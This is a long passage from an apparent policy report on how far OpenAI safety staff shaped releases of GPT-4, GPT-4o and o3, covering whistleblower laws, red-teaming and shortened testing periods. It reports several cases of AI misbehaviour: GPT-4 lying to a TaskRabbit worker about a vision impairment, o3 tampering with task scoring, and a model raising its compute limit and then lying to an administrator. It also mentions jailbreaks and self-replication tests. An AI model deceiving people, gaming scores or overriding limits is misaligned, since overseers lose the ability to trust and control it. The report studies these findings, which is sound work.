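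Saunders and Kokotajlo made the case for binding law in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which urged California's leaders to pass SB 1047. The bill would have required AI developers to publish a safety plan, protected employees who reported unreasonable risks to the state's attorney general, and allowed penalties for developers that caused harm by misleading the public. They argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to most of this, and that the bill would mainly make companies show that they were keeping their word.

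### Which outside rules are binding

Harris warned the Senate hearing about the difference between "shall" and "may". He had watched technology lobbyists in California persuade legislators, often at the last moment, to replace the first word with the second and so turn a duty into a suggestion. The measures that could now support safety staff include some of each kind:

| Measure | Is it binding? | From when? |
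|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn principles | No | Published June 2024 |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: disclosure and whistleblower rules | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: independent audits | Yes, for developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028 |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Only under contracts the companies choose to sign | Pledged September 2026; OpenAI signed with four organisations in November |
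| White House accord with AI companies | No | September 2026 |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the start dates of the state laws. The Illinois law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes furthest. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. OpenAI endorsed it (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), two years after opposing SB 1047 in California.

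The Illinois law's rules for employees may help safety staff more than its audits. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, update the employee every month on the report's status, and send a summary to officers and directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At OpenAI, this would give worried staff a regular way to reach the board, which alone can overrule the chief executive on a release, but a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the launch. Lawyers disagree about whether New York's law protects whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring lists whistleblower protection among the features of all three state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine, which compares their provisions more closely, finds none in New York's.

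Audits under the Illinois law check compliance once a year, so an auditor might not examine a rushed release until months afterwards. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties are small. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. A safety researcher who cites the law in a launch meeting will therefore be relying mostly on her bosses' fear of bad publicity.

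There is no documented case yet of any of these measures changing a release. The Illinois and New York laws have not had the chance to. California's has been in force since the start of 2026, but it works mainly through disclosure, and a company can disclose its safety practices and still launch on schedule. The evaluators have only just started, and the White House accord depends on the goodwill of the companies that joined.

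### How the companies and other sceptics reply

People who resign are unrepresentative of safety staff. They are probably more alarmed than their colleagues, or were less successful at persuading management, and journalists hear from them far more than from those who stayed. About half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers were still there in August 2024, by Kokotajlo's count. Some had moved to teams where they could do similar work after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, who had led that team with Leike, left the same week as Leike and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely.

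But the people who stay are not a representative sample either. They have kept their salaries and shares, and they may have ambitions at the company. Four people who signed the Right to Warn letter were working at OpenAI at the time, and all four withheld their names. So at least a few who stayed shared the worries of those who had left, and public silence is weak evidence of what their colleagues thought.

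OpenAI disputes its critics' account. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. The company set up an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns and, in May 2024, created its Safety and Security Committee. When anonymous sources said that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, a spokesperson said the launch had been stressful for staff but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", according to Windows Central.

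Platformer objected in June 2024 that the signatories of the Right to Warn letter had given few details of what their companies had done wrong and hardly any account of what safe development would look like. In the news coverage accompanying the letter, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper tests, which Microsoft denied. Platformer allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Its writer had also watched other technology companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards, lose interest as commercial pressure grew, and then disband the teams. That history makes the critics' story plausible, but we can't tell from it whether a particular AI launch came too soon.

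Others reject the premise that AGI safety staff should have more power. Goldman reported in 2024 that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered fears of AI destroying humanity overblown and AGI still decades away. If they were right, a manager who overruled those staff to meet a launch date may have made a good decision. A launch that went ahead over an objection shows that the objector lacked influence, whether or not the objection was sound.

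### What the record should show if this view is right

Like the defenders of working inside, the critics expect to find that safety staff added many filters and refusals, which usually fit within a schedule. But they expect that when staff needed more time, executives kept the launch date and shortened the tests, or occasionally skipped a review that their own rules required. They also expect that companies broke promises of staff and computing power when a product needed those resources.

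When a launch did slip, the critics would look for a cause outside the safety team, such as a public scandal, government pressure, an incident too visible to ignore, or a product that wasn't ready. They would expect many overruled objections to become public only after the objectors had left. They would expect others never to come out, because anyone who left OpenAI before it changed its exit agreement had a large financial reason to keep quiet. The public record may therefore be missing failures as well as the quiet successes that Nanda describes.

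The strongest evidence against this view would be a company postponing a valuable launch because its safety staff asked it to, before any public failure and with a rival close behind. The critics could dismiss one such case as an exception, because they claim only that launch dates usually win. Several cases at more than one company would be much harder to explain.

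## What six months of testing changed in GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Its safety staff and the outsiders they recruited had about seven months with the model before release, much longer than testers later had with GPT-4o and o3. If safety staff can change a release when they have enough time and access, there should be evidence of it in GPT-4's release.

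Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and the *GPT-4 System Card* attached to it. OpenAI chose what went into both, though they include many problems it hadn't fixed. OpenAI seems to use "finished training" to mean the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Staff kept adjusting GPT-4's behaviour after that.

### Who did the testing

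OpenAI credits about 60 employees with attacking GPT-4 to find its weaknesses, including Miles Brundage, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who have all since left. The work of safety staff and other researchers overlapped. Johannes Heidecke, who later ran safety at OpenAI, co-led the work on refusals and also worked on the flagship training runs. Safety staff could change how GPT-4 behaved without having to persuade another department, because some of them were training it.

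OpenAI had first used outside red-teamers on a release earlier that year, for its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). For GPT-4, it began recruiting in August and eventually worked with more than 50 experts in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. They first tested a version called GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few protections, and then versions with some protections added. OpenAI acknowledges that it mostly chose highly educated people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that this probably influenced which dangers they looked for.

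### What the testers found

Weapons experts compared GPT-4 with search engines and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. It was most useful to people with no scientific training. It could suggest vulnerable public targets and identify companies that were more likely to break US export rules. But many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use, and nobody got it to design a new biochemical substance. Hacking experts found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code and draft convincing phishing emails, but was bad at writing code to exploit the flaws.

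One red-teamer connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable substances similar to a leukaemia drug. The red-teamer ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address. The leukaemia drug was a harmless starting point, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

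### How the answers changed

The clearest published link between a tester's work and a change in GPT-4 concerns instructions for making a dangerous chemical. One expert wrote the introduction to an easy explanation of a new way to make one at home from kitchen supplies, and left the model to continue. GPT-4-early gave the steps and a chemical scheme, while the released version apologised and declined. OpenAI says it used recommendations and training data from its experts in developing the safeguards, and gives as an example the extra data it collected to make GPT-4 refuse requests of this kind.

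The company relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that left gaps wherever the instructions to the human raters were vague. So staff added another source of feedback, which they called rule-based reward models. A copy of GPT-4 used written criteria to classify each answer, for example as a clear refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe one. The training then rewarded clear refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

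Staff collected training prompts from consenting customers, red-teamers and the models themselves. They also had the models rewrite harmful prompts into very similar harmless ones, to discourage needless refusals. For example, GPT-4-early had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the released version warned that smoking is unhealthy and then suggested duty-free shops.

OpenAI published these results:

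| Measure | Released GPT-4 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to answer disallowed requests | 82% lower | GPT-3.5 |
| Following OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical questions | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on a public set of prompts | 0.73% of the time | 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented facts in OpenAI's own tests | 19 percentage points better | GPT-3.5 |
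| Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | About 60% | About 30% for an earlier version |

The first four rows don't isolate the effect of the safety work, because they compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, and the two models differ in other ways. Measuring the effect on refusals would require knowing how often GPT-4-early answered the same disallowed requests. OpenAI offers only paired examples for that comparison, and describes them as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns.

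Some of the pairs also show the safeguards failing. A user asked both versions to express hatred of Jews in a way that Twitter would not remove. GPT-4-early suggested euphemisms, and the released version still wrote a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism. OpenAI published working methods for getting around the released model's refusals, including one that it called among the most effective then known.

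### An outside test that needed repeating

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. ARC put the model in a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down.

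They broke this into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people online for simple jobs. In one trial the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

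ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. But it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. Weaknesses in both areas had partly limited the earlier versions. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model, and this further training for the task might have made it more capable. When OpenAI was already selling the model, it wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with ARC's own fine-tuning, "before a reliable judgement" of its risky abilities was possible.

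GPT-4 very probably could not spread by itself, so launching without the second test may have been reasonable. Still, OpenAI did not require a reliable answer on this before release. Nine months after the launch, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described the team's approach and suggested that such measurements could inform decisions about security and monitoring.

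### Image input came later

GPT-4 could interpret pictures as well as text, and OpenAI demonstrated this in the technical report. But the system card did not cover images, and most customers could not use image input at launch. During 2023 a small group had early access, including Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired people. On 25 September, more than six months after the text version, OpenAI made the feature broadly available and published the *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023).

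Safety concerns limited what GPT-4's image feature could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which relays a New York Times report, says that OpenAI blurred faces in the pictures that Be My Eyes users sent and switched off descriptions of people. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* describes further red-teaming and the protections that the company added before the broad release.

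It is harder to show that safety concerns caused the six-month wait, because the main evidence is the order of events. The launch of image input was clearly restricted, and safety work probably delayed it.

### Nathan Labenz and the board

Nathan Labenz, who ran a company that used OpenAI's models, received GPT-4 in August 2022 through a customer preview. He was very impressed, and surprised that OpenAI's staff seemed unsure what they had, so he asked whether there was a safety review he could join. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz says he then tested the model unpaid for two months, about 80 hours a week.

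Labenz thought the red team was poor. By his account it had about 30 members, only half of them active, and most knew little about how to get good results from a language model. OpenAI gave them hardly any guidance. The official figure of more than 50 experts doesn't necessarily contradict his count, because he left months before the testing ended. The early model tried to satisfy any request. When Labenz played an extremist who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named them.

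Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version it expected to refuse all unsafe requests. Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and it didn't refuse. He told OpenAI he supported the launch anyway because he thought GPT-4 would do far more good than harm. But he worried that the next model might be too dangerous to release unless the company got much better at controlling its systems. He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, and what OpenAI would do if it still couldn't control a more powerful model. Staff told him they couldn't say anything about that.

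Labenz took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, as friends in AI safety had advised. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, although Labenz had got access as a customer more than two months earlier. Another red-teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to outsiders. When the board member looked into his concerns, OpenAI staff told her that he could not be trusted. She thanked Labenz and said she would pursue the matter internally.

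This account of private conversations comes from one man, who told it a year later. 80,000 Hours notes that he rushed out a podcast interview about it on 22 November 2023, in the days after the board fired Sam Altman, when there was a large audience for stories about the board and OpenAI's management. But he gave the account under his own name, OpenAI thanks him in the technical report, and he isn't hostile to the company. By the time he published, he thought OpenAI had struck an impressive balance between spreading its technology and investing in safety.

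If Labenz's account is right, the board lacked the information it needed to use its power over a release, and he lost his access as a tester after trying to supply some of it. But Labenz was an unpaid outsider, and OpenAI's own safety staff may have had better ways to reach the board. He also did not ask the board member to stop GPT-4.

One tester told the Financial Times (2023) that they had tried hard to make the model recommend conversion therapy to a gay person, but it pushed back. Aviv Ovadya, another member of the red team, thought this kind of testing needed to go further, according to Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*.

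The released GPT-4 refused to answer a question very similar to the one that had worried Labenz. In the system card's example, a user asks how to kill the most people with one dollar. GPT-4-early listed ideas, while the released version declined. OpenAI evidently made progress after he left, whether or not his reports contributed.

### ChatGPT in the middle of the testing

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three months into the testing of GPT-4 and weeks after it removed Labenz. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Labenz took this as very good news, because OpenAI seemed to be trying out its safety controls on a less capable model first. Users got around those controls on the first day, but he thought the controls worked far better than anything he had seen on the red team.

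ChatGPT contributed to the safety work on GPT-4, because OpenAI could use answers that users marked as false to train GPT-4 to make up fewer facts. But Labenz was guessing at the company's motives, and his account doesn't establish that safety staff chose the weaker model or asked for a public trial.

The release is also hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's stated reasons for taking its time with GPT-4, the concern that the model could speed up a race between AI developers and lower their safety standards. Launching another product in the meantime could start the same race. OpenAI says that "recent deployments", probably meaning ChatGPT, taught it that quiet publicity helps little when the public can try a striking new ability.

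### Did the testing decide the date?

OpenAI told customers on its website that it had spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". The GPT-4 system card gives the fear of a race as one reason for spending six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". This is direct evidence that safety concerns influenced the schedule, but it comes from OpenAI, which benefits from the claim, and it doesn't show how much sooner GPT-4 would otherwise have come out.

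OpenAI needed some of that time anyway. The same rounds of training that taught GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests also made it more helpful. Engineers had to build the systems that would run it for customers, and product staff had to work out what to sell. OpenAI invited the customers in the August preview to explore new features and products. The staff who interviewed Labenz weren't sure the model would be good enough for office work. They told the red team only that the release wouldn't be right away. Neither Labenz nor OpenAI says that safety staff got an earlier launch date postponed, so GPT-4 does not meet this report's test for a delayed launch.

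OpenAI's staff adversarially tested the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. They had already tested several similar versions, so this was mostly a final check. Even so, they would have had very little time to retrain the model if they had found a serious problem.

OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce the danger. OpenAI credits four employees with this work, including Kokotajlo. The company released GPT-4 in March without explaining in the system card why it decided against a longer wait. This was not a case of management overruling its safety staff, because the forecasters had estimated only one effect of a delay and had not recommended one overall. But it does suggest that OpenAI was willing to spend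 time making the model safer, and less willing to delay the launch just to reduce the danger from the race.

The testing probably delayed GPT-4's release somewhat. OpenAI also had less reason to hurry, since GPT-4 was well ahead of any other publicly known language model.

### Changing a model and stopping it

Much of what safety staff changed in GPT-4 was in OpenAI's commercial interest. It is hard to sell businesses a chatbot that recommends murder methods or won't discuss cigarettes. The refusals on dangerous chemicals are better evidence of the testers' influence, because it took an expert to find the problem and an ordinary customer might never have noticed it.

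OpenAI also left some known problems unfixed. While on the red team, Labenz wrote a prompt that told GPT-4 to act as a hacker and trick someone by message. The prompt warned that the hacker would go to jail if the target caught on, so the criminal purpose was obvious. He says it worked on every version of GPT-4 until late 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo refused it but still carried out the same deception when given a subtler prompt. He believed OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost and had not made it a priority.

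OpenAI also kept changing the product after the testers had finished. Within weeks of the launch it added plug-ins, which let ChatGPT book travel and order groceries through other companies' services. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert on the red team, had helped make the model safer the previous autumn, but that gave him no say over the plug-ins. He told the Financial Times that they risked leaving humans "out of the loop".

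Stopping the release would have required authority, or at least a rule that staff could cite. OpenAI did not issue its Preparedness Framework until nine months after the launch. The outside experts had no formal say, and OpenAI notes beside their names that taking part was not an endorsement of its release plans. None of these accounts describes anyone on the safety staff asking OpenAI to cancel GPT-4, and even Labenz wanted it released, so we can't tell from this case how OpenAI would have responded to such a request.

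## Shorter testing for GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's safety staff had about six months to test GPT-4 before its release, but about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its launch in May 2024. Some testers had less than a week before o3's release in April 2025. Testing time matters to both sides of the argument about safety jobs, because staff can't ask executives to fix a danger they haven't found. If worried employees have real influence over launches, they should at least be able to protect the time they need for testing.

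### The plan for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, short for GPT-4 Omni, works with speech and images as well as text. The fullest account of its testing is a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal republished in full. The Post spoke to three people familiar with the matter and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, all of them anonymous. The preparedness team ran the tests that the Preparedness Framework called for, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply them.

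The representative said he could see that time would be tight. In April he spoke to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as the model was ready. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

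The fallback plan suited a team in a weak position, because the team only had to persuade executives which version to launch, not to move the date. Executives could agree easily because they would have something to launch either way. Defenders of working inside AI companies expect staff to do best with practical remedies like this one. But the plan only covered dangers the team could recognise within the week. Once the newer version was public, going back to the older one would have meant withdrawing a product people were already using.

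### A party before the tests

Before testing of GPT-4o had begun, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the model. One of the Post's sources complained that the company had planned the party before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

The party is evidence that OpenAI's leaders had settled on a date. It is weaker evidence that they had prejudged the tests, because under the fallback plan some version of GPT-4o would launch whatever the tests showed. The employees who complained mostly expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that the company was treating its much-praised new procedure as an afterthought.

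The testers completed the evaluations in one week. The preparedness team's representative confirmed this and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners.

The representative was defending his team's work, and he told the Post that the team had the full support of top executives. But he also said that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it" and that afterwards his team had said, "Let's not do it again." He had no obvious reason to admit this unless it was true. His admission is better evidence that the schedule was bad than the complaints of people whose role in the tests we don't know.

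### The request for more time

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) added details that October in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, drawing on current and former employees and others who knew the company. One source said the teams had nine days for their safety assessments, probably the same period the Post described as a week, and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. The source also said that the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time and that she told them the timing could not change.

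The reporters' sources attributed the shorter testing to competition with Google. They said OpenAI scheduled its launch event for 13 May to draw attention away from the new AI features Google was about to present at its developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI says that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with the timing of the event, though a company could finish its safety work and then pick the most useful day.

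The same source said that Murati had sometimes delayed earlier models when safety teams asked for more time, over the commercial teams' objections. This is some of the most direct evidence that safety staff at OpenAI could delay a launch with a senior executive's support. But the source was anonymous and did not name the models, so we can't check how long the delays were or how valuable the launches were. On this account, Murati also did not back the safety teams when a major competitor was about to make an announcement, which is when critics would expect safety staff to lose.

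Much of this influence depended on Murati, who announced in September 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI. Her spokesperson denied that the rush to release models had played any part in her decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that he would oversee the technical staff himself for the time being. Anyone who wanted to postpone a launch would now be asking Altman, who had been pushing for a faster release of OpenAI's next major model, according to Kahn and colleagues.

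Some employees welcomed the shift. They told the reporters that certain colleagues were too academic or too worried about safety, and reluctant to release anything. They hoped for fewer internal conflicts as those people left.

### A disputed persuasion score

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covered four categories of risk, including persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something. The company promised not to release a model that it rated "high" or "critical" in any category. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, GPT-4o scored "borderline medium" in persuasion and low in the other three categories, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results.

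A source told Kahn and colleagues that the testing was not completely finished or verified when GPT-4o launched, though the safety team's preliminary view was that it was safe to release. This conflicts with the representative's statement that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The source said a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's limit for persuasion, and told colleagues that its true rating might be high. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests' method, and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely.

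OpenAI may be right about the flaw, but we can't tell without the test results. Its point about safe use is weak, because the company would probably never find out if a chatbot talked someone into a conspiracy theory. Either way, staff were still arguing about the rating after the model was public. With a few more weeks before launch, they could have had that argument while the fallback plan was still available.

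OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so a later model could persuade people better than GPT-4o without crossing any of the framework's limits. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

### What the week left out

The single week covered only part of the safety work on GPT-4o. OpenAI says outside red-teamers had several months with the model. The preparedness team had also tested the earlier version that it kept in reserve.

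OpenAI also delayed some of GPT-4o's features. Held told the Post that the company did so to continue its safety work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, many users had expected the voice feature at launch, but it was due in the autumn because safety tests were still running. Speech brought new risks, such as imitating a real person's voice without permission or identifying someone from a recording.

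OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-4's image input. Safety staff seem to find it easier to get more time for one feature than for a whole model, because the company can still hold its event and announce its product. With GPT-4o, they got more time for voice, where many of the risks were new, but not for the catastrophic-risk tests.

### The promise of more time

Held also told the Post that OpenAI had promised more time for the process in future, though the reported promise did not include a number of days.

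OpenAI's next major launch came two months later, on 12 September 2024, with a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to release it almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, largely to impress investors. Some employees thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough. The team that makes a trained model more helpful and safer was still refining o1 after the launch, although it normally finishes beforehand.

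OpenAI answered with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's Safety and Security Committee. They said that the o1 release demonstrated rigorous evaluations and that the company had delivered the model safely. Their committee had the power to hold back a release, so their approval counts for more than a spokesperson's, but they did not directly address the complaint about time.

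METR tested o1-preview on tasks that a model has to carry out by itself. The model did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" its abilities, meaning it couldn't rule out that o1-preview would do much better with other tools or instructions. Testers usually find better tools and instructions by trying one approach, studying the failures and trying again, so running out of time hurts this work most.

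The next OpenAI model with a known testing period is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. METR received an earlier version a week before release.

### Days for o3

Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, which relies on eight people familiar with the company's testing. They said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, and that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI wanted to release o3 as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week to check it. One person testing o3 called this "reckless" and said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less.

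The story had eight sources, which is a lot for a report of this kind. OpenAI did not deny the main point, and said that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

One of the article's sources, who had also tested GPT-4, said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A team working at the same pace for a week would have missed them. But this comparison probably exaggerates how much a shorter test would miss. Nathan Labenz found GPT-4's outside red-teamers badly organised and mostly inexperienced, so a better team might have found the same problems sooner. Later testers could also start from the GPT-4 testers' methods, though this helps less when a model can do something new, such as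 o3's searching the web and running code while reasoning.

Some outsiders had longer with o3 than the article might suggest. OpenAI's system card for o3 and its smaller sibling, o4-mini, gives METR's work on the two models as 15 days. The periods that sources have given for each model are:

| Model and launch | OpenAI's own testers | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months, according to OpenAI | Six months, according to the Financial Times's sources |
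| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week, according to the preparedness team; nine days, according to Kahn and colleagues' source | Several months for red-teamers |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Unknown | METR received an earlier version a week before release |
| o3, April 2025 | "Days", according to the Financial Times's sources; automated tests throughout training, according to OpenAI | "Days" for some groups; 15 days for METR |

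The rows do not all measure the same work. GPT-4's six months included general research and improvements to the model, while GPT-4o's week was for one set of tests, so the drop overstates how much testing OpenAI cut. The time outside groups had with each model is a better comparison, and it fell from months for GPT-4 to days or a couple of weeks for GPT-4.5 and o3.

### How a shorter period can hold as much testing

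OpenAI's reply about automation is plausible for many of its tests. One of the hacking tests for o3 used more than 100 puzzles in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran each puzzle 16 times, for a total of at least 1,600 attempts. If each attempt took an hour, one computer would need more than two months, but 100 computers could produce the same result in about 16 hours.

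Companies can also reuse tests, whereas GPT-4's testers had to invent much of what they did in 2022. OpenAI tested how well 19 scientists with doctorates could correct faulty laboratory instructions. It only has to do that once, and can then compare each new model with the scientists' scores within hours.

Testing can also start earlier. OpenAI says it ran tests throughout o3's training, including on several partly finished versions, and ended with an automated round on the versions it was about to launch. If so, the last few days were mainly for checking that nothing had changed.

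The outside testers also found misbehaviour in the time they had. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one task, making a piece of software run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. Apollo Research gave a model a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and, when an administrator asked, claimed to have stayed within the original one. OpenAI published both findings in the system card. Neither METR nor Apollo thought the findings meant that o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe.

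Other work is much harder to speed up. Testers need time to think of dangers that nobody has written a test for, and laboratory trials can go only as fast as the experiments. If testers find a serious problem, staff have to change the model and test it again. According to OpenAI's summary, METR's main concern about o3 was the kind of access it had, more than the number of days. METR said that tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only limited assurances about safety. Testers would probably need to examine a model's internal reasoning to detect whether it was hiding its abilities, and testing it during development might also help.

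### The version that testers saw

The Financial Times also reported complaints that OpenAI tested "checkpoints" (versions of a model saved before it was finished) and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one the company evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

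OpenAI's system card gives some support to each side. The company gave outside assessors access to the final launch versions of o3 and o4-mini, and ran its own automated tests on those versions. But METR spent its 15 days testing earlier checkpoints, as ARC had with GPT-4. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested a version of o1 before its release and warned that an updated version might give different results.

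A final round of automated tests should catch a large jump in any ability it measures, but it won't catch a new kind of behaviour that only a person exploring the model would notice. Staff who test only the finished model start late, and the company has to wait for them. Testing earlier versions gives them time to fix what they find, but they then know the released model less well. OpenAI could reassure people by publishing the main scores for both the tested and the released versions, which would show whether the two were "basically identical".

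### Faster tests or fewer tests?

The best way to tell efficient testing from rushed testing is to look at when testers found problems. Stopping after a week was probably reasonable if they made nearly all their discoveries in the first few days, but not if they were still finding serious problems on the last day. AI companies don't normally publish a dated list of what their testers found. The available evidence is the GPT-4 tester's memory of discoveries after two months and the argument about persuasion after GPT-4o's launch. It suggests that testers who stop early can miss something, but it comes from two anonymous sources.

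It would also help to know what happened between the last test and the launch, because OpenAI could run every planned test and still leave its advisers too little time to question the results. Automation saves a lot of time in running tests but much less in interpreting the results. The Safety Advisory Group had to interpret GPT-4o's results at short notice.

OpenAI also seems to have dropped one slow type of test altogether, in which testers fine-tune a model, or give it extra training, on a dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. For example, they might train it on specialised virology data and then ask it how to make a virus spread more easily. People familiar with these tests told the Financial Times that they were expensive because a company has to hire outside experts, collect the data, and use its own engineers and computing power.

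OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind. But according to the Financial Times, it had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score if fine-tuned. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* found that o3-mini's safety report mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve a particular biology task, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for this work and that it was confident in its methods.

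OpenAI did train versions of o3 that rarely refused requests, but that training doesn't teach a model anything new, whereas fine-tuning on virology would. The difference mattered because OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of reaching the High threshold in biology, so even a modest improvement from fine-tuning could change a model's rating.

In the same week that it launched o3, OpenAI published the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which no longer required testing of fine-tuned models. In a post that Fortune quoted, Steven Adler wrote that he was happy overall to see the update but that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In this case, automation can't explain why the testing took less time, because OpenAI had stopped promising to do part of it.

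### Nobody to hold the company to its promise

The evidence up to April 2025 suggests that OpenAI did not keep Held's promise of more time. An o1 source described another rushed launch, and eight people said that staff and outsiders had days to test models. METR had 15 days with o3, compared with a week for GPT-4.5, but Held's promise concerned OpenAI's own process. The company could argue that it kept the promise by testing o3 throughout its training. When Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, asked about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson said that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous", suggested that the reports of reduced testing weren't very fair, and referred the newsletter to the new framework.

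The people best placed to insist on more time had also changed jobs. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of preparedness, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post to work on healthcare in early 2025, a few weeks before o3 came out. OpenAI divided the preparedness work among several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had chaired for about two months.

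Such frequent changes make it hard to enforce an informal promise. Another former employee told Obsolete that even people inside OpenAI found it hard to learn which safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them, and who was responsible for them. A new head of preparedness might not know about an assurance that a spokesperson gave a newspaper the previous summer, and that assurance didn't specify a number of days.

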